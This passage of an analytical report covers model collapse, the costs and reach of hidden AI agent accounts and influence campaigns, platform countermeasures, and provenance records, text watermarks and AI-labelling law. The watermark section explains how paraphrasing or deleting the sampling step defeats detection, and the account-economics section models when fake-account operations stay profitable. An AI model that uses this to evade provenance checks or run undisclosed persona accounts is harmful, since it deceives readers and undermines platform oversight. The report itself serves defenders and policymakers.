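Training text can also get worse without anyone manipulating it, because models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each version of a small language model on text generated by the previous version. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

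When AI models learn from other models' output, rare information disappears first. Suppose 1 in 1,000 posts about a brake mentions a fault that occurs only in freezing weather. If a model learns about the brake from 1,000 random posts, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of them mentions the fault. In that case, the model won't write about the fault, and neither will a later model that learns only from its output. Common remarks then make up a larger share of the text with each generation.

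This depends heavily on throwing the original text away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared models trained only on the latest generation's output with models trained on everything so far, including the original human data. They worked out the error exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, it adds as much squared error as the first model had, so the tenth model has ten times the original error. If each generation's data joins the pile, the *i*th batch is only 1/*i* of the total and adds only 1/*i*² as much error:

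total error = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*i*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

The real web is much closer to the second case. AI text is joining a large archive of human writing, and developers can choose what to train on. They also deliberately train on model output they can check, for instance by keeping only the solutions to math problems that reach the right answer. A general collapse therefore seems unlikely. The risk is greater for subjects with little human text, such as a small language or an obscure product, because a modest number of AI pages could outnumber the human ones.

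Keeping the archive also doesn't help with subjects that don't exist yet. When a manufacturer releases a new bicycle brake next year, models will need riders to describe how it behaves. If most of the early posts come from agents that have never ridden a bicycle, there will be no older text to check them against.

### Whether people stop trusting and taking part

Readers who suspect that some accounts are fake will rightly give less weight to genuine ones. In the earlier brake example, each independent complaint doubled the odds of a fault, so ten multiplied them by 1,024. Now suppose that agents write as many complaints about a sound brake as real riders do, and would write the same number about a faulty one. A fault then doubles only the riders' complaints, so the total rises by half. Each complaint, including those from real riders, now multiplies the odds by 1.5, and ten multiply them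 by about 58.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that suspicious readers may retreat to private groups or trust only famous and verified accounts. A private group keeps most agents out, but it also keeps out newcomers, search engines and chatbots, so an answer given there helps only the group. A well-known reviewer is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous account, but tests only one or two sets of pads, far fewer than a hundred independent riders would. Both responses would make synthetic consensus less effective, but they would also lose much of the information that open forums collect. Neither response is well measured, so the evidence on withdrawal is mostly indirect.

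One indirect test is whether people still ask strangers for help. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (September 2026), Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities. They compared posting from December 2022 through May 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

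Earlier studies had reported falls of 8% to 25% on Reddit and on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. Ibrahim and Zaki reran their analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared on each of 66 earlier dates and often found apparent effects just as large, because communities were already growing at different rates. They also found an 18.3% fall in communities for casual curiosity, but those had been shrinking by about 18% a year before ChatGPT existed. These results give good reason to doubt the earlier Reddit estimate, but less reason to doubt the falls reported on Stack Overflow, which Ibrahim and Zaki did not study.

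AI posts could have hidden a fall in human posts. The AI share of posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones, but that difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide a decline of 8.3%, the smallest that earlier work had reported for Reddit.

The finding is stronger evidence against chatbots replacing forums than against people losing trust in forum answers. The main comparison ends in May 2023, long before OpenClaw made it easy to run an agent. The study counts posts, and people can keep posting while believing fewer of the answers. AI can also send people to forums. Another study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found that Google's AI-written search summaries raised comments by 12% in Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in posts.

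Books provide a second test, in a market where the AI share is already high. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but 12.1% of sales, though their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. None of these books disclosed whether it contained AI text. Books with no detected AI text still held 73% of places among the best-selling 5%.

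Readers have not abandoned self-published fiction, though most could not have known which books to avoid. By the end of the period, books with substantial AI text made up 31% of new entries in the sample's top 25 lists, so readers had not simply retreated to established titles. However, the sample covers almost no traditionally published books, so it would miss readers who switched to famous authors from large publishers.

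A flood of books can also hurt writers who don't use AI. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold. Those multiples are large partly because the sample includes only books published since January 2023, so it starts from almost nothing. In a fairer comparison, which counts each book's sales up to 90 days after release, revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres, even for books with no AI text.

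The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre that AI text reached last and least, where revenue per book rose 35% for books without AI text. This fits with AI books taking sales from other books, but changes in taste or in the number of human authors could also explain some of the difference. If AI books are the cause, authors who write their own books have less reason to continue, and they could begin to withdraw while readers are still buying.

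## What do hidden agents cost to run, and what would make them unprofitable?

A hidden account costs very little. In late 2025, a fake account on Instagram or X sold for about one euro cent, and €10 bought thousands of AI-generated images to post from it. An account is profitable if it earns more than it costs before the platform removes it. Platforms can discourage many operators by raising their costs or removing their accounts sooner. This works much less well against governments, which don't need the accounts to earn money.

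### Who runs the accounts, and what they want

Spammers and scammers want money from the people they reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, very probably based in Cambodia, that found Indonesian men through social media ads. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed the men to staff on Telegram, who charged them growing sums for invented "missions". The scammers' messages suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

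Marketers want readers or chatbots to recommend a product. Sellers of fake engagement want orders for likes, comments and followers, and mostly don't care what they promote. Political campaigns want votes by a fixed date, and may hire a firm such as IntelEye to run the accounts.

States have more varied aims. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes a person familiar with US intelligence as saying that Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, China was concentrating on races that matter to its relations with the United States, and Iran was attacking trust in the electoral system as a whole. States also want to silence people. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands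 of fake accounts.

Some operators fit two of these groups. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one campaign to what was probably a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The company makes money by running the accounts, although the accounts themselves bring in no revenue.

### What AI companies found

AI companies can sometimes see an operation taking shape because its operators use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the news site WDBO, it includes nine influence operations from countries including Russia, Iran and Turkey. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to push one political view over a week.

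OpenAI reports that most posts from two Chinese operations drew little or no engagement. In one, a contractor's staff posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for high electricity bills. The other posted cartoons against US tariffs. OpenAI placed both in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their material spreads. Category One operations stay on one platform and don't reach beyond their own accounts.

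A Russian operation did somewhat better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Its social media posts got few views, but Telegram channels run by the same operators generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three, which covers campaigns on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. Follower counts are weak evidence of a real audience, since anyone can buy followers.

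In February, OpenAI described an operation in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts was one of the main reasons for the difference. That makes an established account more valuable to an operator than a supply of good text.

These reports probably understate what the best operators achieve. The Chinese "cyber special operations" relied on models running on the operators' own computers, which no AI company can monitor. OpenAI also had a stake in its June report, because it uses data centres and because the second operation's wider network falsely claimed that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI acknowledges that the data-centre campaign exploited concerns many Americans already had.

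### The 2026 midterms

*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported in October that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups reviving tactics from earlier elections. People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia had been the most aggressive country online, but there was no evidence of foreign attempts to interfere with vote counts.

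On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people saw it in a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in the previous election. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim to users who asked about it.

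All these accounts predate election day, and none measures whether anyone voted differently. Drozdiak notes that the effect is hard to determine, partly because some campaigns aim to change views on a subject such as Ukraine rather than the result of one race.

### What fake engagement costs

The best price data comes from *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), which reports an experiment for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In autumn 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid commercial sellers to promote them. For €252 they received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, about a quarter of a euro cent each. The price is slightly uncertain because the paper also gives €252 as the total for a separate test with advertisements.

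The sellers delivered about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take slower delivery as a sign of better platform defences, though sellers might also deliver slowly to make the engagement look natural. The researchers checked how much of the engagement was still online after four weeks. After five weeks, they checked how many of the 30,011 accounts behind it the platforms had removed.

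| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

On average the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. But removing an account often did not remove its activity. Someone who bought likes on Bluesky kept all of them, even though the platform had deleted more than half of the accounts that supplied them.

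The researchers also wrote software to open accounts automatically. Facebook and Bluesky suspended those accounts at once. X and Instagram showed a verification puzzle that a paid service could solve, and TikTok and YouTube showed none. No platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts that the researchers reported.

The researchers also used bought fake accounts to run ads, and got 206,234 views for €130. They paid another €121 for fake comments on the ads. Instagram let through more than three times as many comments as they had ordered, and TikTok let through none.

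Fake views are especially cheap. On X, €10 buys 156,000, so 850,000 would cost about €55. Nobody has reported that Storm-1516 bought views for the Talarico video, but a view count alone is poor evidence of how many people watched.

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced some of the sellers' income through cryptocurrency records. One seller, probably based in Russia, received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months, and another received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments. These are minimum figures, because sellers can use many addresses and the unit could link only some of them. The average payments, about $390 and $95, suggest that most customers were small buyers. The accounts in the experiment mainly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, with a smaller but growing amount of political material.

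### When an account pays for itself

A simple rule describes when an account makes money:

profit per account = daily revenue × days before removal − cost

Suppose an account brings in $0.20 a day and costs $2 to set up, including giving it a believable history. If it lasts 30 days, the operator makes a $4 profit. If the platform removes it after 7 days, the operator loses $0.60. The account breaks even after 10 days, which is the setup cost divided by the daily revenue. A platform that usually finds these accounts within a week can therefore make them unprofitable even if it misses a few.

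An operator's profit across a whole network depends on how long the average account lasts. X removed 82% of the accounts in the experiment within five weeks. If it removed a constant share of the remaining accounts each day, that share was about 4.8%, and the average account lasted about 20 days. At that rate, the operator in the example would still make about $2 per account. X would need to remove about 10% of the remaining accounts each day to eliminate that profit. At TikTok's rate, the average account would last more than two years.

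Those accounts were mostly crude, and agents that hold conversations might survive longer. They also cost more to run, because a model has to read text on every run. The representative Moltbook agent described earlier took in about 25,300 tokens of fixed material per run, or roughly 150,000 to 1.2 million tokens a day at 6 to 48 runs. This costs 1.5 to 12 cents a day if the model costs $0.10 per million tokens, and 15 cents to $1.21 at $1 per million. At the higher price, a busy agent that brings in $0.20 a day would lose money however long it survived. An operator can reduce the cost with shorter instructions, fewer runs or a cheaper model.

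Sellers of engagement have thin margins for a different reason: each account earns them little per order. The €252 order brought in about 0.8 cents for each account that took part, so an account bought for 7 cents would need eight or nine such orders to pay for itself. Sellers who register their own accounts probably pay less, but they still need to use each account for many customers, and early removal prevents that.

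### Why states keep going

The rule assumes that an operator stops when accounts lose money, but a government runs them at a loss from the start and funds them as it funds an embassy. Suppose a state employs 300 people at $1,000 a month each and has to replace 5,000 accounts every week at $2 each. It would spend $300,000 a month on staff and about $43,000 on accounts, so doubling the price of accounts would raise the total by only about an eighth.

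Removing an account quickly also does little good if its operator needs it for only a day. X suspended the account behind the Talarico video, but by then the video had reached a large audience and chatbots were repeating its claim.

Removing accounts still sets back a state's campaign, because a new account has no followers. In its internal reports, the Chinese contractor advised staff to build believable personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and separate their activity so that the platform would not connect them. This work would be pointless if accounts were as easy to replace as their price suggests. Even if a platform can't make a state's campaign unprofitable, it can repeatedly force the campaign to rebuild its audience.

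### Raising costs without identifying anyone

Platforms can change the numbers in the rule without asking who is behind an account. The next table applies three such changes to the example account.

| Change | Effect on the account | Days needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | Costs $2, earns $0.20 a day | 10 |
| A $1 sign-up fee | Costs $3 | 15 |
| A posting limit that halves revenue | Earns $0.10 a day | 20 |
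| Almost no reach in the first 14 days | Earns nothing for 14 days | 24 |
| All three | Costs $3, then earns $0.10 a day after 14 days | 44 |

A rate limit caps how often an account can post, reply or vote. It works well against floods like those on Moltbook and forces an operator who wants more output to pay for more accounts, but it does little against an agent that writes three thoughtful replies a day.

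Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees to deter botnets. A $1 fee would be dozens of times the price of a ready-made X account, but a real user would pay it only once. However, most online payments reveal the payer's name, so a platform that wants to protect anonymity would need to accept something like prepaid vouchers. Checking phone numbers is a worse tradeoff because operators can buy a verification for a few euro cents, while real users have to hand over personal data.

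A platform's recommender can show new accounts' posts to few people at first. This delays the operator's income and gives the platform more time to find the accounts before they do much harm. Operators can respond by letting accounts age or buying old ones, and both cost money.

Discounting reduces the weight of engagement that may be fake. If a platform estimates that a vote has an 80% chance of being fake, it can count the vote as 0.2. A buyer would then need 500 such votes to get the effect of 100, and would not easily find out why. Platforms that share advertising revenue with authors could also ignore suspect engagement when calculating payments. Schroeder and colleagues also propose paying nothing for content that malicious swarms spread. A wrong estimate does less damage than a wrongful ban, since the person can still post and vote, but it is harder to notice and appeal.

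### Reddit's figures and the cost to newcomers

Reddit reported in July 2026 that every day its systems block 23 million spam views, catch about 25,000 spam posts and comments, and revoke nearly 2 million fake votes (Engadget, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*). Reddit checks for suspicious signs when someone opens an account, then uses LLMs to look for coordinated behaviour among accounts that pass. It also asks accounts that look automated for verification (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*).

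Reddit says that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget compares this with the previous three months, but Hutchinson and The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) compare it with a year earlier, which would be a much slower improvement. The figure of 23 million prevented views must be an estimate, since nobody can count views that didn't happen. The number of caught posts can rise because there is more spam or because the tools are better, and Reddit credits the tools. None of these figures measures how many agents got through. PPC Land notes that Reddit's post doesn't describe the technical system behind them in detail.

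The figures also don't show how many real newcomers the systems blocked or discouraged. Any measure aimed at new accounts mostly affects people. If 10,000 accounts open in a day and 5% belong to agents, a 14-day delay holds back 9,500 people to slow 500 agents. Someone who needs help with a squealing brake today has little use for a reply in two weeks, and may not come back to answer other people's questions.

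A platform could measure this loss by applying the delay to a random half of new accounts and comparing how many genuine users in each half are still active after three months. It could also let newcomers ask questions immediately but make them wait before posting links or voting. This would protect the people a forum most needs to keep, though undisclosed agents could ask harmless questions too.

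### Monitoring, defensive agents and an observatory

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for coordination between accounts, with public audits of the results. This monitoring checks whether accounts are independent, so nobody has to decide whether their posts are true. It can still mistake real grassroots movements for swarms. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that a government could use a badly designed mandate to punish platforms it dislikes.

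They also propose optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. Users' feedback would help warn others. A swarm could abuse the feedback by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents'.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose defensive agents, which would post clearly labelled corrections or warnings where the platform had verified manipulation. They call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation and watermarks on every message. The agents would also have to post sparingly to avoid drowning out human users.

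Defenders also can't counter hostile swarms just by matching their numbers. Platforms often reward content that provokes fear or outrage, and honest defenders can't use deception or false identities. Experiments in which conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs give some support for defensive agents, but the participants had agreed to talk.

The last proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, nonprofits and international institutions that would collect evidence of influence operations in a standard form. Platforms would provide limited, privacy-protecting data for researchers to study in secure environments, and journalists and whistleblowers would add evidence. The observatory would publish verified incident reports that regulators could use as evidence for penalties, but it would not impose penalties itself. This could help against state-run operations, since a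 report that links accounts across platforms makes it harder for an operator who loses one network to carry on with the others.

An observatory would need political support, which Schroeder and colleagues admit is doubtful. Domestic politicians are often among the main sources of misleading information and may not want it investigated. In the United States, according to Drozdiak, the Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and a similar centre in the intelligence services, arguing that they restricted free speech. Independence from any one government would protect the observatory from such a decision but leave it without the power to demand data.

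### What platforms gain and lose

Fake accounts can make a platform look busier, and platforms sell advertising partly on the size and activity of their audience. Users can't easily tell which accounts are fake, so they don't leave for a competitor with fewer of them. Platforms can also profit from advertising fraud. A December 2025 Reuters investigation, cited by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, reported that Meta tolerated widespread ad fraud from China to protect billions in revenue.

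Reddit has reasons both to tolerate hidden agents and to remove them. Advertising brings in 94% of its revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so it benefits from a large and active audience. But it also sells AI companies access to its discussions, which are worth little if marketers write them. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to tolerate as much fake activity as they can without driving users away, and to reduce it only when it threatens their business.

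Audited bot figures could reduce a platform's incentive to keep its bots. Suppose two platforms each report 100 million users, of which 10 million are bots. If one removes its bots, it reports 90 million and looks smaller to advertisers than its rival. If an independent auditor publishes the bot share for both, advertisers already know that each has 90 million real users, so removing the bots doesn't make a platform look smaller. A platform has little reason to volunteer for an audit alone, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest that advertising markets and app stores could exclude platforms that don't comply.

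An auditor would need to choose the sample and keep it secret from the platform. TikTok was the only platform that discussed the NATO centre's results with the researchers. TikTok removed the fake engagement from the posts the researchers showed it, but left the fake engagement on the rest.

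## Can labels and watermarks show where a post came from?

A label or watermark can show that a post came from an AI system, but a post without one may still be AI-generated. Companies and users with nothing to hide add these marks, while someone running a hidden agent can remove them or choose software that never adds them. The marks still help, because much AI content comes from people who aren't trying to deceive, and a mark that survives is stronger evidence than a detector's estimate based on wording.

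Provenance is evidence of where a piece of content came from and how someone made or changed it. A signed record is attached to a file, a watermark is part of the content itself, and a label is a notice shown to readers. Platforms often use signed records and watermarks to decide which posts get a label.

### Signed records

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

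Suppose a rider photographs a cracked brake pad with a camera that supports the standard. The camera creates a record of the device, the time, perhaps the location, and a hash of the picture. The hash is a number that would change if anyone altered the picture. The camera signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is. If the rider later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed record, which describes the crop and refers to the camera's record. An AI image generator can sign its output in the same way, with a record that AI made the picture.

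Anyone who receives the file can check it with software that recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and looks up the certificate in a list of trusted issuers. If everything matches, they know whose device or program signed the file and that the protected parts haven't changed since. The picture could still be misleading, because the rider could have photographed somebody else's brake or a screen showing an AI image. The camera's signature also doesn't prove who runs the account that posted the picture.

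The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture into a new file without the record, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Platforms may also discard the record when they re-encode uploads, according to *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026). A reply typed into a comment box normally has no file to carry a record, so Content Credentials do little for the short text replies that agents are most likely to write.

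Forgers can also exploit weaknesses in the standard. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed file without the checking software noticing. They also changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which the phone stores in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect. In an earlier demonstration, a Nikon camera signed an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Unchanged files can also fail the check. One image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

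Krawetz developed a competing standard, SEAL, and so has an interest in the outcome. But the team demonstrated the flaws on real files, and its advice not to rely on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence seems sound. In an ordinary discussion, forged records are probably a smaller problem than missing ones. Most genuine pictures have no record, so someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph can post it without one.

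### Watermarks in text

Copying a watermarked text also copies the watermark, because the watermark is in the choice of words. Computer scientists at the University of Maryland published the best-known method in 2023. A language model writes one word (strictly, one token) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the odds of the green words. The division changes at every word, so readers don't notice anything odd.

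Someone with the key can recreate each division and count the green words. If the green list covers a share *p* of the vocabulary, a writer who knows nothing about the lists will use a green word about *p* of the time. A text of *T* words should then contain about *pT* green words, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)*T*). If it contains *g* green words, its score is:

*z* = (*g* − *pT*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*T*)

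The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds the expected count. For example, the green list might cover a quarter of the vocabulary, and the watermark might raise the share of green words to about 45%.

| Length of text | Green words | *z* | Chance that an unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 11 | 2.2 | About 3% |
| 75 words | 34 | 4.1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
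| 200 words | 90 | 6.5 | Less than 1 in a billion |

The watermark is equally strong in all three texts, but a short text has too few words to distinguish a watermark from chance. If a platform flagged every 25-word reply with 11 or more green words, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every 100,000 human replies. If it required a score of 4, a 25-word reply would need at least 15 green words, and only about one in ten watermarked replies would have that many.

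A platform with the watermark key could score several replies from one account together. Ten replies of 25 words each would score about 7.3 if a single watermarked model wrote all of them. Text classifiers also become more accurate with more of an account's posts, but watermark detection doesn't depend on the model having a recognisable style.

Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because the colour of each word depends on the word before it. Suppose an operator has a second model rewrite a 200-word post, and only a third of the words still follow the same word as before. The share of green words falls to about 32% and the score to 2.2, no better than for the short reply. Reaching a score of 4 would take about 675 words of such text.

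An operator running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can avoid a watermark without paraphrasing the text. The software that picks the words usually adds the watermark, so the operator can delete that step. Some state campaigns already run models on their own computers.

It is also hard to decide who should have the key. If only the model's developer has it, everyone else must trust the developer's verdict. If it is public, an operator can keep editing a post until its score drops, or write a post full of green words and blame an AI company for it. Perhaps partly for these reasons, marking is still limited. *AI Watermarking* (2026) reports that developers are marking more of their models' output, but mostly images.

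### What a missing mark shows

A valid AI mark is good evidence that an AI system produced the content, and a valid camera signature is fairly good evidence that a camera recorded it. A missing mark is much weaker evidence, whether for or against AI origin.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated, and the platform labels a third of those, or 67. Of the 933 pictures without a label, 133 are AI-generated, so a missing label lowers the probability that a picture is AI-generated only from 20% to 14%. If the picture came from an operator who always removes the marks, the label would be missing either way, so its absence should not change the probability at all.

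*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a distinction in signalling theory between signals that are hard for a liar to fake and conventional signals, which are reliable only if other people punish lying. An account's own label saying that it is run by AI is a conventional signal. Laws can punish operators who lie, at least those a regulator can reach.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU, China and California all legally require marking or disclosure of AI content, according to Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*. The duties fall on different people.

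| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Design the system so that people know it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Put machine-readable marks in the output and offer a way to detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
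| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users | Label deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed | 2 August 2026 |
| California's bot law (Senate Bill 1001) | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote | Disclose the bot | July 2019 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of AI systems with over a million monthly users | Mark AI images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
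| The same act, as amended in 2025 | Large online platforms | Show users provenance data and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post AI content | Add visible labels and hidden marks, and check uploads for them | September 2025 |

The later EU date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed some other parts of the Act for more than a year but gave older generators only four extra months to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

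The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the EU rules to specific cases. They aren't binding, but they include "AI bots on social networks" among the systems that must disclose themselves. An agent must reveal that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. A provider that can't predict where its agent will meet people should instruct it to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. An agent that praised brakes on a forum without disclosing itself would break the EU rules, even if it ran on open-source software.

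The disclosure rules don't cover most AI-assisted posts. If a person pastes a chatbot's answer into a thread, readers aren't interacting with the AI directly, so Article 50(1) doesn't apply. Article 50(4) exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity, even when they spread deepfakes on social media. A professional who publishes AI text on a public matter can also omit the label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The company behind the chatbot must still mark the chatbot's text, unless the chatbot only corrected grammar or made other minor edits. But this duty applies only where technically feasible, and a 25-word reply is too short to hold a detectable watermark.

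The guidelines also exempt AI systems that researchers use only for science, such as those used to test whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A covert experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView could therefore arguably comply with Article 50, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code's second draft encouraged detailed records of which system produced the content, who provides that system and when it ran, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026).

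The AI Act doesn't require platforms that only host other people's posts to keep any of these marks, though the Commission "strongly encourages" them to. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users to reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so, but largely leaves the choice of measures to the platforms.

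California's bot law is narrower than the EU's rule. It covers the marketer with a hidden agent on the cycling forum, but not an agent that misleads people for other purposes, such as harassing a journalist. The state's AI Transparency Act doesn't cover text, but it goes further than the AI Act in regulating platforms, which from January may not knowingly remove provenance data that meets recognised standards.

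China's measures cover text and give platforms the most explicit duties. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI if it finds other traces of generation. The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels. But an AI service may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the service keeps a log.

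### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Seven weeks after the EU rules took effect, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how four platforms handle marks. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down the street, 15 of which contained detectable marks. They uploaded the files from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. They also collected 10,722 public posts to measure how many AI labels users can see without opening a post's description.

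| Platform | Test uploads that got a label | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both contained valid Content Credentials, so having a standard doesn't mean that every platform reads it. YouTube labelled a video whose only mark was a visible logo, perhaps because it also uses its own detection system. An earlier test by the publication Indicator found labels on only 14% of uploads to Instagram and about a third of those to TikTok. Platforms have probably improved since then, though the two tests used different files.

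The researchers then downloaded the files again where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except the watermarks that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can detect, which is a clear advantage of watermarks over attached records. Only TikTok consistently attached a new record to files it had labelled as AI. So if someone saves a labelled video from another platform and reposts it elsewhere, the second platform may have nothing to check.

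Platforms labeled real posts less often than the test files. Three researchers examined 500 of the collected posts and identified 75 deepfakes, which they defined as realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine. Of the 43 that came up in searches for subjects such as war, floods and Trump, only 14 had a platform label. Because the sample is small, the true share with labels could be from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

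The researchers counted a post as AI only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes, which could make the share too high or too low. Platform labels can reveal AI that experts overlook, as they appeared on five posts in which the researchers had found no clear signs of AI.

Many labels still depend on creators being honest about their use of AI. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had added roughly 40% of the labels themselves. X doesn't require creators to label AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms say they look for marks embedded in uploads, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when human work is wrongly labeled as AI. YouTube now lets creators remove labels added by its own detection system, but not labels based on more reliable evidence such as Content Credentials. This distinction is sensible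 because a detection system can mistake human work for AI.

The audit examined only pictures and video, so it gives no direct evidence about how platforms would treat an agent's written replies.

### What labels do to belief

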